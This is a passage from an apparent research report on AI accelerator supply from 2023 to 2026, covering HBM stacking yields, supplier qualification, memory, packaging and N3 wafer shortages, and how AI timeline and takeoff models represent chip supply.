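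In 2023 a typical HBM stack had eight memory dies and held 16 gigabytes, according to Patel and colleagues. Each HBM4 stack in Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has 12 memory dies and holds 36 gigabytes. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so it contains 96 memory dies.

Samsung bonds the dies by putting an insulating film between them and joining each layer with heat and pressure, while SK hynix melts the solder and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound. With either method, thin dies can warp, and heat does not easily escape from the middle of a tall stack. Patel and colleagues considered stacking and packaging the main difficulty in making HBM, and attributed SK hynix's early lead to its experience with both.

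HBM4 also needs a more advanced base die. Samsung makes its own on a 4-nanometre logic process, and Gerke reported in September 2026 (*Samsung*) that HBM4 had taken more than half of the company's 4-nanometre capacity. SK hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. Memory production therefore now depends partly on logic fabs.

### How stacking multiplies losses

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of success, a 12-layer stack has a yield of 0.99^12, or about 89%.

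| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The table assumes that layers fail independently and that the maker tests the dies before stacking them. Without testing, dies from wafers with an 80% yield would produce a working 12-layer stack only 7% of the time. But wafer tests cannot detect damage from later bonding, and a failure in the last layer wastes all the good dies below it. Memory makers reduce these losses by including spare memory cells and vertical connections, much as Nvidia includes spare processor blocks.

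### Why HBM uses so many wafers

A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. They expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. The vertical connections and the wide data interface take up silicon that could otherwise hold memory cells, and stacking causes further losses.

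Better stacking would remove only part of the difference. If a threefold ratio reflects an 80% stack yield, perfect stacking would lower it to 2.4.

If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes four times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU use as much capacity as 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM made up about 9% of demand for memory bits in 2026. Supplying those bits would take 22% of memory wafers at a ratio of three, or 28% at a ratio of four.

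Weak sales of phones and PCs can free some wafers for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would release ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, but that the same wafers would make only enough HBM to meet 20 to 27% of that demand. A 10% fall, closer to what the analysts expected, would meet 8 to 11%, and they thought memory makers had already planned for a decline of that size.

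AI servers also use ordinary memory. Each Nvidia Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as the earlier Grace processor. For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors, making the ordinary memory takes about two-thirds as much wafer capacity as making the HBM. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that data centres will consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Phone and PC makers are competing for the rest at higher prices.

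### Reported yields for HBM3E and HBM4

Memory makers rarely disclose yields, but in May 2024 an SK hynix executive told the Financial Times that the yield of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, had almost reached the company's 80% target. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"* described this as the company's first public yield figure for HBM3E. The executive also said that SK hynix had halved HBM3E's production time, which would let engineers test improvements sooner.

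The HBM4 figures come from the Korean press. TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) gives the Samsung figures and the first SK hynix figure. The November figure is from Yang (2026), *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*.

| Product | Date | Reported yield | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix HBM3E | May 2024 | Almost 80% | SK hynix executive |
| Samsung HBM4 | February 2026 | Below 60% | Seoul Economic Daily |
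| Samsung HBM4 | August 2026 | 80% | Seoul Economic Daily |
| SK hynix HBM4 | August 2026 | In the 80% range | Infostock Daily |
| SK hynix HBM4 | November 2026 | Above 70% | Chosun Biz |

Samsung had hoped to reach an 80% yield by the end of the year. It got there in about six months, which gave it at least a third more working stacks from the same number of starts. CoWoS had much less left to gain in 2026 because its yield was already about 98%. Raising Samsung's yield from 80% to 100% would add only another 25% to its output of working stacks.

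The two figures for SK hynix may measure different things. A company with yields of 90% for memory dies and 85% for stacking has an overall yield of about 77%, and a reporter could be given any of the three figures. SK hynix has not confirmed either figure. It said in October that HBM4 yields had exceeded its plan and that it had raised its target, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (Kwon and Park, 2026).

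### Qualification, a loss that defect curves miss

Before buying HBM in volume, an accelerator designer tests whether a supplier's stacks meet its requirements for speed, heat, power and reliability in its own package, a process called qualification. Stacks that work as memory can still fail qualification, and the supplier's yield for that customer is then effectively zero.

Samsung announced a 12-layer HBM3E stack in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because of heat and power consumption, which Samsung disputed. Korean newspapers did not report that the 12-layer stack had passed until September 2025. AMD had already named Samsung as a supplier for its MI350 accelerators that June, so the delay limited Nvidia's supply of HBM more than the world's.

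Suppose a supplier has a third of the world's HBM capacity. Raising its yield from 70% to 80% would increase world output by about 5%, but failing a major customer's qualification would cut that customer off from a third of the capacity. A forecast should therefore treat qualification separately from yield, as an event with an uncertain date, like Blackwell's packaging fault.

Micron put the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, but growth was uneven, partly because the timing of suppliers' HBM3E qualification changed. Epoch AI had to allow for this when it estimated HBM supply by quarter. It estimated that quarterly sales fell from $7.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $6.5 billion in early 2025, then reached $11.2 billion by the end of 2025. These estimates rely on uncertain market shares, but other reports also described a drop in shipments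 in early 2025.

A supplier's record with one generation of HBM is a poor guide to how it will do with the next. In 2023 SK hynix had more than 95% of the market for HBM3, and Micron was struggling to make the best grade of the older HBM2E. Patel and colleagues doubted that Micron would ship leading-edge HBM in early 2024. Yet Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in the quarter ending in February 2025 and nearly reached $2 billion two quarters later.

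Samsung qualified its HBM4 ahead of SK hynix, changing the order of suppliers again. Before the HBM4 ramp, TrendForce reported that SK hynix had chosen the established DRAM process it already used for HBM3E, while Samsung had chosen a newer one and was having yield problems with it. By early 2026, Samsung had raised that process's yield above 80%.

In October 2025, SK hynix planned to begin shipping HBM4 before the end of the year, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix*. The company said in Song and Choi (2026), *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027*, that mass production began in the second quarter of 2026. It did not expect HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in its shipments until the fourth quarter. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had passed SK hynix in HBM revenue by the third quarter.

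### Nvidia's speed target

Much of the difficulty with HBM4 came from the speed Nvidia wanted. The industry standard specifies 8 gigabits a second for each data connection, or pin. Nvidia wanted about 11, which memory makers struggled to deliver at acceptable yields. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that SK hynix and Samsung were closer to the target than Micron.

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, twice as many as earlier generations, and Rubin has eight stacks. These numbers make it possible to convert Nvidia's published bandwidths into the speed each pin has to reach:

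| Date | Rubin memory bandwidth | Speed per pin |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, early target | 13 TB/s | 6.3 Gb/s |
| January 2026, raised target | 22.2 TB/s | 10.8 Gb/s |
| June 2026, expected early shipments | About 20 TB/s | 9.8 Gb/s |
| September 2026, revised specification | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s |

The first and third rows come from Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributed the January increase to competition with AMD. The final figure is from Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), which noted that Nvidia changed its product pages without an announcement.

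Some stacks that fail at 10.8 gigabits a second will pass at 9.4, so lowering the requirement raises parametric yield and lets Nvidia use more of what the memory makers produce. Rubin keeps its 288 gigabytes of memory and its advertised arithmetic speed, but some workloads will run more slowly.

Memory may not explain the whole revision, because Nvidia also cut the speed of NVLink, its connection between GPUs, by 17%. There is also no agreed explanation for the slow memory. In June Wccftech relayed an unconfirmed report that poor base dies from Micron and SK hynix were the cause. If so, better yields on the memory dies would not have solved the problem.

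### The shortage of 2026 and the new memory fabs

SK hynix said in October that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Contracts with 14 customers covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. The rest of the claim depends on orders still under negotiation. Customers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, although SK hynix takes deposits to discourage this. The company expects memory to remain in short supply through 2030.

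SK hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. After that, the company is relying on a new site in Yongin, whose first fab should start up in 2027, and on another Cheongju fab called M17. It is putting up the buildings early but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools as demand requires. This protects it from overbuilding, which has repeatedly hurt memory makers, but means a finished building does not guarantee more memory.

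Other memory makers cannot add capacity much sooner. Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage* projected that Micron's new fabs would come online in 2027 and 2028. According to CSIS, a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start operating.

SK hynix plans to double its memory capacity in five years, or about 15% growth a year, but it expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25% in 2027 alone. HBM output can grow faster than total memory capacity while makers shift wafers to it. TrendForce forecast that HBM shipments, measured in bits, would rise by 50 to 60% in 2027, but that demand would grow faster.

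Memory makers have less reason to shift wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM when ordinary DRAM is more profitable. A wafer produces three to four times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, so HBM has to sell for three to four times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue, and stacking adds further cost. HBM used to earn higher margins, but suppliers had agreed its prices in advance, and the shortage then drove up the price of ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026, margins on ordinary memory were close to or above those on HBM.

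Accelerator companies can pay more to keep wafers in HBM production. Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, reports that SK hynix has agreed on its HBM prices and volumes for 2027 and expects the difference in profitability between HBM and ordinary memory to narrow considerably. Each wafer that moves to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer and raises the price HBM has to match.

### Using less memory in each accelerator

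Accelerator designers can also build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory by using stacks with fewer layers. SK hynix said in October that some customers were moving from 12 layers to eight for this reason.

With 12,000 tested memory dies and a 99% success rate per layer, a maker would get about 886 working 12-layer stacks or 1,384 eight-layer ones. The shorter stacks would supply 56% more accelerators, each with a third less memory. Total memory would rise by about 4%, because a failure in a shorter stack wastes fewer dies.

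Nvidia has considered a much larger cut to the memory of Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. It had planned up to one terabyte of HBM4E per GPU, but has tested versions with 192 and 256 gigabytes, less than the ordinary Rubin has. Kwon (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, relayed these details from The Information and attributed the possible cut to a likely HBM4E shortage and doubts about the yield and qualification of 12-layer stacks. Nvidia had not settled the design in August. TrendForce, in *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), expected the choice to depend on qualification results and how many wafers suppliers assign to HBM.

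Forecasts in H100-equivalents would miss most of this change, because the unit doesn't account for memory. If each Rubin Ultra had 256 gigabytes instead of a terabyte, a large model would need more of them to hold it, and the H100-equivalent rating would overstate each chip's usefulness for some work.

### China's stockpile and its own HBM

Chinese companies face a tighter limit because the United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung in anticipation of export controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

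SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. At 16 gigabytes a stack, that is about 5% of global HBM demand in 2026. Higher processor yields at SMIC would use up the reserve sooner but would not increase the number of accelerators it could supply.

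Once the stockpile runs out, output depends on domestic memory and whatever Chinese companies can obtain despite the controls. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the main candidate to supply domestic HBM. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected it to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for roughly 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. CXMT had little experience making HBM in volume, so the estimate depended on how quickly the company could learn to stack the dies.

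Huawei announced its own HBM the same month. It planned to use one version in an accelerator due at the end of 2026, with 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. That is half Rubin's capacity and about a fifth of its revised bandwidth. Slower memory is easier to make, so Huawei may be able to produce it in useful quantities well before Chinese suppliers can match HBM4.

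## Which input limited accelerator output from 2023 to 2026

An accelerator needs compute dies, HBM and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of these sets how many a manufacturer can ship. Each supply supports a certain number of accelerators:

- dies = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per accelerator
- packaging = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer
- memory = HBM stacks started × stack yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

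Output is the smallest of the three, less the packages that fail:

accelerators = packaging yield × min(dies, packaging, memory)

A failed package wastes its dies, its HBM and the packaging capacity used to assemble it. Better packaging yield therefore raises accelerator output whichever of these inputs is scarce, while better die or HBM yield raises it only when that component is scarce.

### A worked example with Nvidia's B200

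To estimate the B200's production cost, Epoch AI assumes two dies of about 800 mm² each, a die yield of 40 to 70% with 60% most likely, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95%. The example below uses 60% for dies and 80% for packaging, the midpoint of its range. It also assumes 72 dies per logic wafer, as for the H100, and 15 packages per CoWoS wafer, the earlier geometric estimate for a 3.5-reticle interposer. Each B200 has eight HBM stacks, and the example assumes that 80% of stacks work, close to SK hynix's figure for HBM3E.

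Suppose suppliers provide 20,000 logic wafers, 25,000 CoWoS wafers and 4 million HBM stack starts in one month. The table shows how many B200s each input could support before packaging losses, and how many ship.

| Case | Dies | Packaging | Memory | B200s shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 432,000 | 375,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Die yield rises to 70% | 504,000 | 375,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
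| Die yield falls to 40% | 288,000 | 375,000 | 400,000 | 230,000 |
| HBM yield rises to 90% | 432,000 | 375,000 | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| Packaging yield rises to 95% | 432,000 | 375,000 | 400,000 | 356,000 |
| 20% more CoWoS wafers | 432,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| 20% more CoWoS wafers and HBM yield of 90% | 432,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 | 346,000 |

Die yield affects output only below 52%, where dies become the scarcest input and every further drop in yield reduces shipments. Adding 20% more CoWoS capacity raises output by only 7%, because memory then becomes the limiting input.

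When dies are plentiful, a higher die yield still saves a little money. At $17,000 a wafer, raising die yield from 60% to 70% saves about $140 per B200 once packaging losses are included. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates packaging losses at about $1,000 per GPU.

The formula leaves out two options that manufacturers have. They can store surplus dies until packaging or memory catches up, so a high die yield in one quarter may add to output in a later one. They can also change which products they make, which can matter more than any yield when memory is scarce. The 3.2 million good stacks in the example hold 76.8 million gigabytes, enough for 400,000 B200s with 192 gigabytes each but only 267,000 B300s with 288.

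### How Epoch AI measures the three inputs

Epoch AI's chip components dataset estimates how much of the world's supply of each input went to the four largest US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. These estimates help identify which input limited production, since a count of finished chips is not enough to do this.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue from AI computing products by estimated prices. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is fairly close for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell.

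Sales figures leave out unsold chips, but those chips also used wafers, packaging and memory, so Epoch AI adds Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a cut-down version of the H100 for China, and Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI then converts chips into components using a bill of materials for each model, including its yields, and assigns the components to the earlier quarter in which the factories used them. To estimate supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by a wafer price, about $20,000 for N3 and $17,500 for N5, and scales up the result to account for TSMC's market share. It measures HBM in dollars and CoWoS in wafers. Because most of these numbers are uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times in a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each one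 at random from its plausible range every time, and reports the median with a 90% interval.

| Period | Four designers' share of CoWoS supply | Four designers' share of HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |
| All of 2025 | About 87% | About 90% |

The same designers used only about 10% of advanced logic wafers (N3 and N5 families) in 2025. The fabs had little spare capacity, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers. They could not get more CoWoS capacity this way in early 2025, because almost nobody else was using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic "a softer constraint" in these years.

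### Why Epoch AI's figures differ slightly

A shorter analysis by Epoch AI gives somewhat higher shares for 2025, including about 12% for logic. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of supply.

| | Shorter analysis | Detailed methodology |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between die and shipment | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Advanced logic wafers available | 3.2–3.5 million | About 3.8 million |
| CoWoS wafers available | 580,000–625,000 | About 640,000 |
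| HBM available | $31.6 billion | $35 billion |
| Four designers' share of logic | About 12% | About 10% |
| Four designers' share of CoWoS | Over 90% | About 87% |

The shorter analysis matches the chips shipped in 2025 with components made earlier, when factories were producing less. The detailed methodology moves demand to the quarter of production and compares it with that quarter's supply. Comparing the detailed version's demand with the shorter analysis's smaller supply raises the logic share from 10% to 11% and the CoWoS share from 87% to 93%. The two versions also treat half-finished chips differently, and Epoch AI's FAQ gives another lag for logic, 12 weeks. None of these choices changes the ranking of the inputs.

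### How far to trust the quarterly shares

Epoch AI is rightly more confident in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones. For the first quarter of 2025, many of the simulated draws have the four designers using more CoWoS than existed. The 97% for HBM in late 2025 may be too high, because Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and the model counts some January production in the previous quarter. On the other hand, the model doesn't include any memory that Google and Amazon had stockpiled, and counting it would raise the share.

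Independent estimates support the broad picture. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Epoch AI's counts of N3 wafers for 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. The largest disagreement is over Google. JP Morgan estimated that Google's partner Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI attributes 81,000 to TPUs, though Broadcom's total may include chips for other customers.

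A more basic weakness is that Epoch AI assumes die yields instead of measuring them. Only a very large error would change the conclusion, since even if yields were half what it assumes, the designers' share of logic wafers would be just 20%.

### From packaging to memory to N3 wafers

Packaging limited accelerator output in 2023 and still did at the end of 2024, when the four designers used 98% of the packaging supply.

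More than a third of HBM went elsewhere at that time, but it was not idle, because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3–1.7 billion. The controls then left more of the supply for American designers, who soon needed it.

TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity over 2025, and the four designers' share of it fell below 90%. Their share of HBM rose as the B300 replaced GPUs with much less memory. Nvidia's spending on HBM almost tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market doubled. By late 2025, memory had replaced packaging as the main limit. Packaging still partly limited output because supply differed between versions of CoWoS. By mid-2025, CoWoS-S had begun to pile up in inventory, while CoWoS-L,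 which Blackwell needs, remained tight.

Logic became scarce next, as the main accelerator designs moved to N3 at the same time. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that utilisation of N3 lines rose from about 70% in early 2025 to near or above 100% late that year and stayed there. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered wafer fabrication the dominant bottleneck. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) put N3 output at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. That was roughly 30% above Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 but still did not meet demand.

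| Period | Scarcest input | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | CoWoS packaging | Unpackaged H100 wafers in 2023, 98–99% of CoWoS in use around the start of 2025 |
| Later in 2025 | HBM | Four designers' share reached 97% while their CoWoS share fell to 84% |
| 2026 | N3 wafers, with HBM close behind | N3 lines full, HBM sold out |

The 2026 row is the least certain, because Epoch AI's dataset ends in 2025 and several inputs were scarce at once. CNAS cited a report that analysts had cut their forecast for Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million chips to 3 million because of a lack of CoWoS. In December, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* listed packaging, optical components and circuit boards as further limits on Broadcom. The scarcest input can differ between companies, depending on what each has reserved.

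Some of this is deliberate. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS expansion around the supply of N3 wafers, because idle packaging lines would waste money. As suppliers match their plans to one another, the three quantities in the formula move closer together, so relieving one shortage raises output less before another input becomes the limit.

CNAS also says that power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI expansion in 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with the sequence above, because a power shortage limits how many accelerators companies can switch on, while packaging and memory limit how many the factories can make. A power shortage can still reduce chip production indirectly, since a company that expects to run short of electricity will order fewer chips.

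The order in which inputs limited output determines when better yield of each kind could have raised it. Better packaging yield could have helped throughout the period, most of all during Blackwell's difficult start. HBM yield mattered in 2025 and 2026. Die yield, which gets the most attention, made little difference to the number of accelerators until N3 wafers ran short.

### How much growth came from capacity, yield and design

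Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, and the components data allow a rough breakdown of that growth. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million advanced logic wafers made worldwide in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four designers used 7.1% of them in 2024, or roughly 180,000 wafers, and about 10% in 2025, or roughly 380,000.

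| Source of growth, 2024 to 2025 | Multiplies output by | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced wafers made | 1.53 | 47% |
| Larger fraction of wafers used for AI | 1.41 | 37% |
| More computing power per wafer | 1.16 | 16% |
| Total | 2.5 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Better designs and higher yields both raise computing power per wafer, so yield accounts for at most part of the 16%. The table relies on Epoch AI's assumed yields and fixed wafer prices, so a price increase would be counted as extra wafers. "More wafers made" includes both new capacity and fuller use of existing fabs. Even so, more than four-fifths of the growth appears to have come from using more wafers.

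This is compatible with the usual view that better chips drive much of the growth, because new accelerators also contain more silicon. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which would account for half of a 2.5-fold increase. But a B200 has two large dies where an H100 has one, so part of its extra performance comes from using twice the wafer area. A forecaster who multiplies the 2.2-fold growth in AI wafers by the 1.6-fold growth in performance per chip would get 3.5-fold growth, which counts that extra silicon twice.

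Design matters more when the measure includes memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic alone.

CoWoS allows a separate comparison of capacity and yield during a period when packaging was scarce. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, capacity rose from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, a factor of 1.87. If packaging yield for Blackwell rose from 80% to 95% over the same year, that would have added another factor of 1.19. Capacity would then account for 78% of the increase in good packages and yield for 22%. The yield figures are illustrative and probably overstate yield's share, since TSMC made many other packages on its mature CoWoS-S lines.

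### Yield gains have a ceiling

A manufacturer that raises yield from 60% to 90% gets 1.5 times as many good chips from the same wafers, but even perfect yield would then add only another 11%. Capacity, by contrast, can keep growing for as long as companies are willing to pay for it.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Time to increase by half |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's N3 and N5 capacity | 25% a year | 22 months |
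| TSMC's CoWoS and SoIC capacity | 80% a year | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times a year | 5 months |

Raising yield from 60% to 90% equals about five months of growth in AI computing power at recent rates. If wafers are the only scarce input, it equals considerably more months of growth, because wafer capacity grows slowly.

### New generations start the curve again

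Manufacturers have to keep learning how to raise yields because each new process, package or memory generation starts with low ones, and accelerator companies adopt one of these nearly every year. For example, SemiAnalysis explained that Nvidia used CoWoS-L for Blackwell's larger package because large pieces of silicon are hard to handle, which reduces yields. But CoWoS-L started with lower yields than the older CoWoS-S. Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60% at the start of 2026, although the company had been making HBM for years.

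Yield remains a concern because learning restarts with each new generation, but it isn't a permanent source of growth. In a hypothetical case, a new generation begins every two years, and yield climbs steadily from 60 to 90% in the first year and stays at 90% in the second. Output rises 50% during each climb and loses that gain at the next restart. Yield averages 82.5% over the full cycle, so a manufacturer that could start each generation at 90% would make 9% more chips, equivalent to about five weeks of growth at 2.5 times a year.

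The loss is much larger at the start of a cycle, when output is a third below what a mature process would give. A forecast for a single quarter that ignored this could be badly wrong. In practice, the drop is usually smaller because companies keep making the old generation while the new one improves, as Nvidia did with Hopper.

When yield learning restarts on several inputs at once, output also falls less than it would if all the losses compounded. Rubin, for example, moved Nvidia to N3 and HBM4 together. If poor yields cut the supply of good dies by 20% and of good memory by 30%, and the two had been in balance, output would fall by 30%, the larger of the two losses, rather than by the compounded 44%. Only packaging failures compound with the other losses.

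The record of growth over several years favours the argument that yield gains are bounded. The 2023 shortage had almost nothing to do with yield, and output grew in 2025 mainly because AI companies obtained more wafers, packaging and memory. The reply to it explains some of the timing, such as Blackwell's late start and the rapid improvement in Samsung's HBM4 during 2026. Epoch AI sees hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant, and says it could reflect a lull between generations. Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales for the quarter ending in July 2026.

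Die yield deserves more attention now than it did in 2023 because N3 wafers are scarce. Raising the die yield of N3 accelerators from 60% to 70% would produce 17% more good dies per wafer. TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity takes about eight months to grow by that percentage. Accelerator makers would still need memory for the extra dies, and memory is also scarce.

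## How timeline and takeoff models represent chip supply

The scarcest input to accelerators changed twice in three years, from CoWoS packaging to memory and then to N3 wafers. The main timeline and takeoff models contain no variable that would have changed either time. Most represent chips by developers' spending and the computing power a dollar buys, or by a list of annual growth rates that the modeller sets in advance. One estimate counts wafers, but it mentions yield only in a footnote.

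### Spending multiplied by price

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast that became known as biological anchors. She used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much. The physical side of the projection is a product of two terms:

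training compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × computation per dollar

Tom Davidson summarised Ajeya Cotra's growth rates in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In her model, computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run climbs to about $200 billion and then grows by only 3% a year, so from that point the run's physical compute grows by about 36% a year. The plateau represents a limit on budgets rather than on factory output. Any developer with the money gets the chips, so yield, packaging and memory could affect the model only through the price of compute.

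Davidson's own Full Takeoff Model starts from the same product but splits the spending term:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI computing × share of it used for the largest run

In Davidson's model, the share grows two- to threefold a year (his report gives both figures) once the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential, then levels off at around a tenth. Chip supply enters the model through world spending, which doubles every three years, or grows 26% a year. He based this rate on semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a fab, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

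Computation per dollar depends on research. By his estimate, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has brought about five doublings of computation per dollar, and progress quickens as AI takes over more of the research. Several limits apply:

- Computation per dollar has a ceiling, and research pays off less as it gets close.
- Hardware research can absorb at most 1% of world GDP.
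- The model separates the stock of AI chips from annual production.
- New research reaches the best chips only after a delay, because manufacturers may have to upgrade fabs or build new ones.

The delay is the closest thing to a ramp in any of these models, but a fixed delay moves the whole curve later without making it less steep. In Davidson's median results, computation per dollar doubles every 2.7 years when full automation of cognitive work is five years away, and every 0.3 years when it is one year away. The shorter doubling time is about 16 weeks, roughly as long as one lot of wafers spends in the fab. Chipmakers could overlap several generations of design, but they would replace each one before its yield had time to improve.

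Davidson allowed for too little growth in chip supply. He had world spending and computation per dollar each doubling every three years at first, which together imply growth by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Yet his 26% annual growth in spending is very close to the 25% a year at which TSMC is expanding its N3 and N5 capacity. He may have estimated fab expansion well but missed how many wafers AI companies could take from other customers. Rerunning the Full Takeoff Model with newer data on both compute and algorithms moves its median date for AGI from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

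### A rising cost of fast growth

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), lets supply push back through cost. Buying chips faster makes every chip more expensive, by this formula:

total cost = Q ÷ (χ·a·H) × ((1 + a·i·H ÷ Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock of computing power, H is the computing power a dollar normally buys, and i is the annual value of new hardware at that normal price, so i·H ÷ Q is the rate at which new chips add to the stock. The parameter a scales the effect, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and depend on specialised equipment. Old hardware drops out of the stock at 30% a year, so part of each year's purchases only replaces it.

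The table works the formula through with a = 1 and χ = 3, which are illustrative values.

| Annual growth of the stock | New chips as a share of the stock, per year | Average cost of $1 of hardware | Cost of the next $1 of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $1.33 | $1.69 |
| 1.25 times | 52% | $1.61 | $2.32 |
| 2.2 times | 109% | $2.48 | $4.36 |
| 3.3 times | 149% | $3.24 | $6.22 |

At the 3.3-fold growth seen since 2022, a buyer would pay more than three times the normal price on average. Biological anchors leaves this effect out.

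Unlike a real chip factory, the formula has no waiting time, so a buyer who pays enough gets the chips at once. Cost also depends on the number of new chips relative to the installed stock, and previous factory output has no effect. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e installed and annual production has to jump from 2 million to 6 million. With the same parameters, the average cost of a dollar of hardware rises only from $1.10 to $1.33, although tripling production could take years of building.

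GATE also assumes better planning than the industry has managed. In the model, a single planner chooses all investment to maximise future consumption and, in the standard version, knows in advance what AI will be worth. That planner would have started more N3 fabs in 2023, easing the 2026 shortage. Users can switch on uncertainty about how much compute automation needs, which tends to reduce early investment, but the planner still gets the hardware it pays for without delay.

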